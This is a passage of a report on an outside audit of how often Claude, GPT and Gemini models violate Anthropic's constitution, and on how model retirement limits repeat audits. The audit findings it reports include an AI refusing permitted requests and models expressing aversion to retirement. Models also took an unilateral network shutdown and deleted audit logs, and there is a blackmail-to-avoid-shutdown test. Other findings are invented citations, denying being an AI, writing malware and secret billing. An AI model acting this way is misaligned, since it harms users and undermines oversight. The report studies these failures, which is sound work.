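| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 30 | 15.0% | 10.7–20.6% |
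| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 15 | 7.3% | 4.5–11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 | 9 | 4.4% | 2.3–8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 7 | 2.9% | 1.4–5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.8–4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 33 | 12.4% | 8.9–16.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 31 | 15.0% | 10.8–20.5% |

The fall from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 is much too large to be chance. The smaller gaps are less certain, because the researchers ran most requirements only once per model to save money, and they describe the method as highly noisy. The number of conversations also varies by model, from 200 to 267, so the models can't all have faced exactly the same mix of requirements.

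An appendix to the study gives lower counts: 27 violations for Sonnet 4, 8 for Sonnet 4.5, 7 for Opus 4.5, 6 for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Sonnet 4.6. It also lists fewer flagged transcripts (5 for Sonnet 4.6 instead of 20), so the two sets of figures may be based on different thresholds. The Claude models rank in the same order in both sets, but the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 shrinks from six violations to one.

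### Failures that disappeared and failures that remained

Three kinds of failure appeared in older Claude models but not in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. The first was breaking a hard constraint, one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. Opus 4.5, for example, wrote about 600 lines of code for attacking industrial control systems when the investigator presented the request as training material for security analysts. The second was giving in to pressure. Sonnet 4.5 refused three questionable requests in one conversation and reversed itself each time the user pushed back. The third was needless refusal. Opus 4.5 wouldn't say "I love you" on a paid companion app whose instructions allowed it.

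Most of the remaining failures involved competing instructions. The constitution tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but also to follow the deploying company's instructions in most cases. In four of its seven violations, Opus 4.6 denied being an AI. In another, it was monitoring a computer network at night, mistook a routine backup for an attack, and disconnected 2,400 clients after about three minutes without a reply from staff. The researchers suggest that such failures may reflect problems in the constitution more than in the training.

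The absence of hard-constraint violations is weaker evidence than it looks, because only ten of the study's highest-priority requirements concern hard constraints. A model that broke them in a quarter of conversations would still complete ten conversations without a violation about 6% of the time. Anthropic found serious failures in Opus 4.6, according to the researchers' own comparison with its system card. In one case, the model recognised that a chemical product was fentanyl and still gave detailed guidance on making it.

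### Judging older models by a later standard

Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) all came out before the constitution, but Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 on an earlier version of it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got the model to reproduce a long description of its values, which became known as the soul document. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Two Anthropic employees who shared the constitution on LessWrong noted that it keeps almost all of the soul document but is more than twice as long.

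Sonnet 4's rate of 15% therefore measures how far its behaviour was from a document Anthropic published eight months later, not how well it met the standard in force when Anthropic trained it. Nolan (2026) describes that earlier standard as a list of separate principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist.

The date makes little difference for some violations. Sonnet 4 wrote a complete set of malware, deleted audit logs to hide its activity, and set up a subscription cancellation process that secretly kept charging the customer. Any reasonable standard from May 2025 would have counted these as failures. Developers differ on other requirements, such as how openly a model should discuss confidential instructions from the company deploying it.

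GPT-5.2's results suggest that such choices can matter a lot, because a model that fits its own developer's standard well can still have a high violation rate on another. The researchers also tested models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution. GPT-5.2 violated OpenAI's document in 3.6% of conversations at medium reasoning effort, but violated Anthropic's in 15.0%, the same rate as Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.6 violated OpenAI's in 5.6% and Anthropic's in 2.0%. The researchers attribute three of Sonnet 4.6's eleven violations of OpenAI's document to real disagreement between the companies.

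However, to save money, the researchers used Sonnet 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5 as the investigator for the OpenAI document. A weaker investigator might find fewer violations, which could explain part of GPT-5.2's improvement but not Sonnet 4.6's higher rate.

One way to separate changed behaviour from a changed standard is to sort the requirements by whether the older standard already contained them. Suppose that 120 of Sonnet 4's 200 conversations tested requirements found in both standards and produced 12 violations, while the other 80 tested new requirements and produced 18. Its violation rate would be 10% on the shared requirements and 22.5% on the new ones. If Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 2% on both, the fair comparison under the older standard would be the fall from 10% to 2%, rather than the overall fall from 15% to 2%.

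Applying the new document to the older models is still reasonable for some purposes. Anthropic wrote that it wanted "all current Claude models" to have the qualities the constitution describes, and it was still serving Sonnet 4 at the time. Users can therefore learn from the study how closely the models on offer in early 2026 matched what Anthropic then wanted. To find out whether Anthropic has become better at meeting its own standards, researchers would have to test each model against the document in force at its release. The resulting rates would also be hard to compare, because a short list of principles may be easier to satisfy than 205 detailed requirements.

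Anthropic also says it doesn't intend the constitution as a rigid legal document and expects to keep revising it. Someone repeating the study should reuse the original 205 requirements, because a list drawn from a revised text would make it a different test.

### Whether constitution training caused the improvement

Semafor reported that the constitution appeared to be working, since models trained on it broke its rules much less often than older ones. But the violation rate fell more from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, neither of which was trained on the constitution, than from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, which was. The researchers concluded that a well-run training process might explain the improvement without any special contribution from the constitution.

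Experiments that change only the training can answer this question better than comparisons between generations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained experimental models at Anthropic on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has used such methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, so these methods probably contributed to the lower violation rates.

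The same work shows that a narrow test can miss a difference between generations. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Opus 4.5 scored zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models in situations unlike its training, which is consistent with how the outside study ranked the models.

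Newer models may also have done better because the test suited them. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Anthropic uses automated tests much like Petri's when developing its models. One of the researchers replied that they had asked an Anthropic employee, who thought the methods were different enough for the results to be interesting. Newer Claude models are also better at telling tests from real use, and the study didn't correct for this. Another commenter questioned using Claude to decide what violates its own constitution, which could favour Claude models over GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

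A second search method found no comparable improvement. The researchers used SURF, which repeatedly adjusts single prompts to find those that most reliably produce a given failure, on 55 of the highest-priority requirements. These are the confirmed violations:

| Model | Violations found by SURF | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 101 | one-sided political framing, needless refusal |
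| Opus 4.5 | 93 | invented citations and data |
| Opus 4.6 | 88 | invented claims |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 106 | invented data, especially in mathematics |

SURF concentrates on whatever failure is easiest to produce, so these counts aren't violation rates and can't establish that Sonnet 4.6 behaves worse than Sonnet 4.5. They do show that a determined search could still easily find failures in the newer models, and that Petri had mostly missed one of the most common. A commenter argued that invented facts are a failure of ability and should be counted separately. Doing so would also make it easier to compare the remaining violations across generations.

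### Comparison with Anthropic's system cards

The researchers compared their findings with the system cards for GPT-5.2 and the four newer Claude models and found that they agreed in overall direction. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 had low levels of misaligned behaviour, broadly comparable to those of Opus 4.6, and on some measures the best alignment of any Claude model so far.

Some disagreements came from the type of test. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests, yet Petri got it to write the industrial attack code by building a plausible story over several turns. Anthropic also reported progress in reducing invented facts in Sonnet 4.6, but 72% of the violations that SURF found in that model were fabrications. A model can invent fewer facts in ordinary use and still invent them reliably when a search finds the right prompts.

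Anthropic's tests found problems that Petri had missed, especially when models operated a computer through its screen. In that setting, Sonnet 4.6 completed spreadsheet tasks connected with human trafficking and organ theft, although it refused similar requests in text. An older model also did better on some of Anthropic's measures. Without additional safeguards, Sonnet 4 refused 77% of disguised requests for malware, while Sonnet 4.5 refused 52%. The outside study's single rate halved between those two models, so it doesn't show this decline in refusals.

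Anthropic has since published its own constitution test in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The test scores models on 15 dimensions, according to the summary in *Constitutional Adherence*. The comparison models were Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also appear in the outside study's results, and two models are too few to link the tests.

### The cost of a rerun

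The researchers spent about $9,000 on the whole project. The two main experiments, on Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, involved 3,110 conversations, which therefore cost less than $3 each on average. At that price, testing one more model on all 205 requirements would cost about $600. The constitution test probably cost more per conversation because it used Opus 4.5, the more expensive investigator. The $9,000 presumably excludes the researchers' time.

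Repeating every requirement five times would cost about $3,000 per model. For Sonnet 4, this would reduce the standard error due to chance in the conversations from about 2.5 percentage points to 1.1. It would also help check the steady improvement the researchers saw in OpenAI's models, whose violation rates fell from 5.1% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-5.1 and 3.6% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 differ by only three violations in 197 conversations each. Lowering GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from medium to low made a larger difference, raising its violations from 7 to 14.

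The scaffold may also affect the results. When the researchers repeated 39 of the tests on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with a coding persona and real tools, the number of flagged transcripts fell from 14 to 6. They took this as preliminary evidence that coding work doesn't weaken a model's alignment. The drop also suggests that anyone repeating the study should keep the original scaffold.

### Which of the models are still available

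Money is no longer the main obstacle to repeating the study. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives these dates for its own platforms:

| Model | Violation rate | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | retired 15 June 2026 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | retired 30 November 2026 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.4% | due to retire 22 January 2027 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | available until at least 5 February 2027 |
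| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | available until at least 17 February 2027 |

Anthropic has retired the two models with the highest rates. The other three range from 2.0% to 4.4%, and the study's sample is too small to reliably distinguish even the highest of these rates from the lowest. Someone who repeats the study through Anthropic's own service therefore can't check its main result, the fall from 15% to 2%. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some Claude models they host, so access may last longer there.

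The test will soon be impossible to reproduce on Anthropic's service, because Opus 4.5 was also the investigator and judge. Haiku 4.5, which reviewed the flagged transcripts, is still active, but Anthropic's guarantee to keep it available ended in October, and the company can retire it with 60 days' notice.

The researchers published transcripts, so a new judge can rescore the retired models' conversations. Someone could also run the three remaining models with both Opus 4.5 and a newer investigator before 22 January to see how much a change of investigator affects the results. The 1,230 conversations would cost roughly $3,600 at the study's average price. Three models are too few for a reliable conversion rule, but the results would show whether the newer investigator finds many more violations in the same models.

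## The retirement of Claude Opus 3 and who can still test retired models

By December 2026, Anthropic had retired every Claude model released before October 2025. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which paying users could keep using after its official retirement.

Anthropic released Opus 3 in March 2024 and gave notice on 30 June 2025 that it would retire the model in January 2026. On 4 November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the company promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as it exists. It listed lost research among the downsides of retirement, because people can still learn a lot from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones. Its other concerns were users who value a particular model, models that had misbehaved in tests to avoid replacement, and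 the possibility that models have interests of their own.

Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model stayed on claude.ai for all paid subscribers, and anyone else who needed it could request API access. The company said it intended to grant these requests liberally. Normally, when Anthropic retires a model, the company keeps the weights and the public loses access, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* pointed out.

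Anthropic chose Opus 3 for its character, which many users and researchers find compelling, and made no similar promise for other models. An auditor would probably have chosen differently. Opus 3 is much older than any other available model, so it could widen the spread of scores in a set of common models. But no Claude model from the following year and a half is still generally available on Anthropic's platforms, and results from Opus 3 can't show how a revised audit would change the scores of models from that period.

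### Keeping the weights, running the model and letting others run it

"Preserving" a model can mean keeping its weights, keeping it in working order, or letting outsiders use it, and Anthropic has promised only to keep the weights.

A model's weights are a file of numbers that needs suitable chips and software to run. Both change over the years, and old code tends to stop working when something around it changes. Anthropic's commitment doesn't mention the software. If the company revived Sonnet 4 in 2030 with a new program, the model's scores might differ from those of 2025 even with identical weights. Pape and colleagues found such differences when they ran open-weight models with different programs.

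Subscribers can chat with Opus 3 on claude.ai, but this may be of little use to an auditor. A behavioural audit needs hundreds or thousands of automated sessions in which the tester controls the system prompt. Those sessions require the API, and Anthropic decides who may use Opus 3 there.

| Model | Weights kept | Status on Anthropic's platforms | Who can audit it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | yes | in service until 22 January 2027 | anyone with an API account |
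| Opus 3 | yes | retired but still running | people whose request Anthropic approves |
| Sonnet 4 | yes | retired | nobody, unless Anthropic makes a special case |

A note on Anthropic's help page *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) covers other retired models. Anthropic supports API access to "certain retired models" in special cases, takes requests through a form and charges its standard prices. The note doesn't name the models or give the criteria.

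The separate researcher programme gives successful applicants $1,000 in credits for AI safety research, which they can use only on Anthropic's standard models. Participants get no exemption from the company's usage policy, and Anthropic acts against organisations whose requests break it too often. A behavioural audit can easily do that, because auditors have to ask for harmful help to find out whether the model gives it. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can get an exemption through an internal approval process.

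An old protocol's settings may not work even on a model still in normal service. In the API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's replies are. Earlier API versions still accept it for older models, but return an error if a user changes it from the default on Opus 4.7 or any newer model. A protocol that sets the temperature to zero can therefore still run on Opus 4.6 through those versions, but not on Opus 4.7.

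Studies that compare model generations suffer most when a model becomes unavailable. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models express a strong aversion to their own retirement and that newer ones express significantly less. Checking this with better-designed interviews would require access to Opus 4, one of the older models, which Anthropic retired in June 2026.

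### How long the public can rerun a model

The dates in this table come from Anthropic's list of retirements. The fourth column counts from the date in the snapshot's name, which can be a few weeks before the release.

| Model | Snapshot | Retirement | Months | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 29 Feb 2024 | 21 Jul 2025 | 17 | 181 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 22 Oct 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 12 | 76 |
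| Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 | 189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 | 114 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 Mar 2024 | 20 Apr 2026 | 25 | 60 |
| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 | 62 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 | 61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 | 61 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 (planned) | 15 | 60 |

The Sonnet and Opus models released since October 2024 have lasted 12 to 15 months. Anthropic has also shortened the notice it promises before retiring publicly released models. In autumn 2024 it promised at least six months, with a footnote, and by late 2025 it promised only 60 days.

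Sixty days is enough to run a finished test, since METR needs one to two weeks per model, but it is hardly enough to write a new one. Whether auditors can run two successive versions of an audit on the same model therefore depends mostly on how often they revise the audit. If models stay in service for 13 months and their release dates are spread evenly, all of them will be in service for at least one revision when the audit is revised every 12 months. That share falls to 72% with revisions every 18 months and 54% with revisions every 24 months.

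An auditor who often revises a protocol should have enough Anthropic models to run on both the old and new versions. In early December 2026 the company offered 13 distinct active models, counting each pair of Fable and Mythos models as one, plus Opus 4.5, which would remain available for a few more weeks. But all of them date from October 2025 or later, so comparing one with a model from 2024 would require linking scores across several protocol versions, which is error-prone.

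### What it costs to keep an old model running

Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. That would be true whether each extra model cost $300,000 or $30 million a year, so the total cost can't be estimated from this statement.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes two costs of keeping old models available. Engineers have to keep each model compatible with changing systems. The company also has to either reserve chips for the model, which is expensive, or load it on request, which is slow and also expensive. Mowshowitz doesn't know these costs to within a factor of ten, but he still thinks Anthropic should keep its major models available, perhaps with slower service and at a higher price.

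An outside analysis written soon after Anthropic announced Opus 3's deprecation offers a rough guess that the model has about a trillion parameters and needs 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips. With an assumed discount, those chips would cost about $25,000 a month, or $35 an hour, and could handle about 20 conversations at once. If Anthropic paid for the chips only while people were using them, the service would break even at 7% of capacity.

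The chips have to be ready before requests arrive, and researchers' requests come in bursts. According to the analysis, one set of chips could serve about 250 heavy users if they all worked at unrelated times, but only about 25 once the simulation allows for working hours, long sessions and waves of shared interest. Anthropic also forgoes $120,000 to $170,000 of income a month per set if research keeps the chips 25% busy and a current model would keep them 70% busy.

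For large automated experiments, the analysis estimates a total loss of $200,000 to $400,000 a month. This estimate is weaker because it comes from speculation by Claude Sonnet 4. The sample experiment behind it also appears ten times too big, since it is listed as 80,000 requests but 400 samples in each of about 20 conditions make 8,000. All the figures depend on guesses about the model's size and Anthropic's hardware.

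The analysis proposes letting people use Opus 3 without a review, with a limit of about five requests a minute each. The limit is meant for people chatting with the model, but it would also suit many audits, since an auditor who has waited months for a new protocol can wait a few weeks for results. A run of the constitution test, with 205 conversations of up to 30 turns, needs at most about 6,150 replies from the target, which would take about 20 hours. Anthropic's own audit, with 4,100 sessions, would take about 17 days if each session had 30 replies.

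Another proposal is to restart retired models only from time to time. This would benefit auditors considerably, because they need an old model mainly when a protocol changes, although one critic expected it to have most of the costs of continuous service and few of the benefits. At $35 an hour, running Opus 3 for one week every quarter would cost about $23,500 a year in chips, compared with $307,000 for running it all year. A week is probably long enough. At the analysis's assumed rate of 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) a minute for one set of chips, 4,100 sessions of 30 replies with 500 tokens each would take a little over five days.

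The saving in staff time would be smaller. Engineers would still have to make the old software work on current machines before each restart, and replace it when the company changes its chips. One participant in the debate expected that an efficient system for occasional use would take a company's best engineers weeks to set up and would then need constant maintenance. Anthropic could spread that work across all its retired models by scheduling them one after another on the same chips.

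### The case for deleting a dangerous model

Keeping weights also carries a security risk. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom imagines that Anthropic releases a model and later discovers that it is extremely dangerous, for instance because it can help people build biological weapons. This could happen because tests before release can miss abilities, and a capable model might hide them. Anthropic would then have to shut the model down quickly, but if it kept the weights, someone could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should in that case break its promise to keep the weights, and that the scenario is plausible enough that the company shouldn't have made the promise.

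A reader replied that Anthropic could store the dangerous weights offline in a high-security facility, let safety researchers study them there, and delete them on a fixed date. This would greatly reduce the risk of theft over the internet, though not the risk from insiders. Until then, the developer could still run new tests for auditors. After deletion, only the transcripts would remain, so it would be worth running as many scenarios as possible beforehand.

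The security argument is weak for most legacy models, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download a better one. It is stronger for recent models with restricted access, such as Mythos. The company could answer the objection by adding an exception for severe danger to its published promise, which has none.

Some critics want Anthropic to publish the weights of its retired models instead, which would solve the auditors' problem. Mowshowitz thinks this demand is unreasonable, mainly because the weights would reveal trade secrets. He worries more about what would happen to the weights if Anthropic closed, since its promise to keep them lasts only as long as the company, and he suggests arranging for someone else to take them over.

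### Practice at OpenAI, Google and the cloud platforms

OpenAI promises longer notice than Anthropic: at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. It allows itself exceptions for safety and legal reasons. In October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though it gave six for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's models have also tended to stay in service longer:

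| Model | Snapshot | Shutdown date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 | 17 |

After OpenAI shuts down a model, some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team. That could suit a large company maintaining a product better than an academic who needs the model for three days.

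A retirement announcement may apply only to the consumer product. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that those models would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but OpenAI made no change to the API at that time, so auditors could still test GPT-4o for most of the year. Opus 3, by contrast, stayed in the consumer app but left the open API.

Google's Gemini models can disappear much faster, sometimes without an error message. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so the tester notices. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it began redirecting all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which came out on 13 October, are also due to be redirected on 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. An auditor who reran tests under the old name after the switch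 would get a full set of scores for the wrong model. Comparing a few hundred replies with stored ones, as described for the eight safety benchmarks, should reveal the change.

This has already affected the January 2026 protocol of Petri 2.0, which used Gemini 3 Pro as one of its three judges. Google announced on 26 February that it would shut down the model's preview version, and did so 11 days later. It then pointed the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Someone who repeated the protocol through the Gemini API in April would have got different scores from a different judge, possibly without knowing it. Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5, one of the two investigators. Opus 4.5 is due to be retired in January, and GPT-5.1, which was both investigator and judge, in April.

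Google also restricts some models before it retires them. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In September, Google said it would keep serving them until further notice, but only to people who had already actively used them. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the few models with published scores on both the first and second versions of Petri, so new users could no longer run it to link the two versions. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, several users reported losing access before the published date, including a student whose bachelor's thesis depended on the model.

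Cloud companies that resell models often keep them for longer. Amazon's service is called Bedrock, and its dates for Claude models appear in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*:

| Model | Retirement by Anthropic | End on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 Feb 2026 | 13 Nov 2026 (two regions) |
| Sonnet 4 | 15 Jun 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2026 | 8 Jan 2027 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Nov 2026 | 8 Apr 2027 |

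Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* listed 23 August 2026 as the shutdown date for Claude 3 Haiku, four months after Anthropic retired the model on its own platforms.

Only existing customers get these extra months, because Amazon closes a model to new customers once it marks the model as legacy. Existing customers may also lose access after 15 days without a request, and prices can rise in the final months. An auditor who wants to test Sonnet 4.5 in March 2027 should have started using it on Bedrock before 8 October 2026, and should send it a request at least every two weeks. This would restore one of the two retired models in the constitution study. The other, Sonnet 4, is no longer on Bedrock either.

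Notice periods vary more for models that arrived on Bedrock from 7 September 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle* says each model's page states whether users will get six months' notice or 45 days. After the final date, access requires a private arrangement with the model's developer, so the auditor must again ask Anthropic or OpenAI.

Open-weight models also leave commercial services, but anyone who has the weights can still run them on rented chips. Amazon removed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2026 and plans to drop DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and many others on 30 March 2027. Llama 3.1 405B's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model fits on eight H200 chips. Renting them would cost about $30 an hour, or $5,000 a week, at the retail price that the Opus 3 analysis assumed.

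### What the law requires developers to keep

The EU, California and New York regulate the developers of the most advanced models. Their rules deal with documents, and none requires a developer to keep a retired model in working order.

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its strictest part, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", and treats evaluations as part of a model's whole lifecycle. Signatories must keep detailed records of their safety and risk work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For models with systemic risk, the AI Act also requires a detailed description of the developer's evaluations and their results.

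Ten years is much longer than the 12 to 15 months for which Anthropic usually serves a model. If the records include complete transcripts, a new judge model could rescore them long after the model is retired. But a developer could describe an evaluation in detail without keeping every conversation, and a new judge can't rescore conversations from a summary of scores. Regulators could easily help auditors by stating that the records must include transcripts, the scenarios and the exact settings.

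The Code may also give developers a practical reason to rerun old models. It relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and a developer needs comparable scores for both models to show this. If its tests have changed since the earlier model came out, the most direct way to get those scores is to run that model on the new tests.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. Its retention rule requires them to keep the full versions of documents they published with confidential information removed for five years. New York's RAISE Act went further in the version the legislature passed in June 2025. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the procedure, for as long as a model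 was in use and five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Even the original bill would have preserved only the test procedure, which would have let outsiders repeat an old test on new models but not run a new test on an old model.

### An outside auditor's options

An outsider who wants to score an older model on a new protocol can test the model before retirement, ask the developer for access, ask the developer to run the test, or use open-weight models instead.

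| Route | What the auditor can verify | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before retirement | the prompts, settings, replies and scores | that the name still refers to the original snapshot |
| Access on request | the same, and whether replies match stored ones | that the developer doesn't choose requests by their likely results |
| The developer runs the test | the transcripts, and results on models that both can run | that the developer used the right weights and returned every run |
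| Open weights | the exact weights and every detail of the run | that the developer's own service used the same weights |

Testing a closed model before it is retired gives the most control, costs the least and requires no permission. But the new protocol has to be ready before retirement, as it was when METR ran two models on its new tasks shortly before OpenAI deprecated them. An auditor whose protocol is unfinished can run the old model on draft scenarios and store the transcripts. If half of 400 drafts are kept unchanged, the auditor will have 200 conversations with the retired model, as many as the constitution study had for Sonnet 4. The final audit would have to use the same investigator and scaffold, and the auditor shouldn't look at the old model's results when deciding which drafts to keep. For Opus 4.5, an auditor who started on 5 December 2026 would have 48 days to do this.

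Access on request lets an auditor use a protocol that didn't exist when the developer retired the model. The auditor writes the prompts, sees the replies, and can check them against replies from before the retirement. But the developer knows who is testing which model, and can refuse without giving a reason. If it tended to approve requests for models that would do well, the set of models tested on both the old and new protocols would be biased, and the auditor couldn't measure the bias. One safeguard is to request access to all the models needed before anyone has run the new audit, and to publish the full list with the developer's answers.

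A developer that runs the test itself keeps control of the weights and doesn't need to offer the model to the public, so this is the most realistic option for a model that is too dangerous or too expensive to serve. The auditor sends the scenarios and code, receives the transcripts and scores them with an independent judge, but can't see whether the developer left out bad runs.

As a partial check, the developer and the auditor can both run the protocol on a model that is still in service and compare the results. This would catch crude selection but not mild selection. Suppose the model's true violation rate is 15% and each side runs 200 conversations. The developer could report a rate as low as about 9% before the gap became statistically significant. With 1,000 conversations on each side, the limit would be about 12%. The check also assumes that the developer treats retired models the same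 way as the one it knows the auditor can test.

Sending the scenarios also gives the developer a copy of any that the auditor was keeping secret, and these could end up in the training data of its next model, by accident or otherwise. The auditor could send a separate set for retired models and never use it on later ones, but it would then need to show that both sets are equally difficult. Some critics of Anthropic's policy have suggested an independent custodian. A nonprofit would hold the old weights and run tests for outsiders, so the developer wouldn't see the scenarios and the auditor wouldn't see the weights. Both would have to trust the custodian, and no major developer has announced such an arrangement.

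Auditors have to take the least on trust when they use open-weight models. They can publish a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the model file changes, so that others can confirm they have the same model. They can also rerun the model on every future protocol with the same program and settings. But these reruns can't provide a score for a closed model. If Claude and GPT models react differently to a revision, as Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did when researchers made Petri's scenarios more realistic, a conversion rule based on Llama and Qwen models may be wrong for both. Auditors who rely on open-weight models should also run as many closed models as possible on both versions of the protocol while those models are still in service, to check how well the rule fits them.
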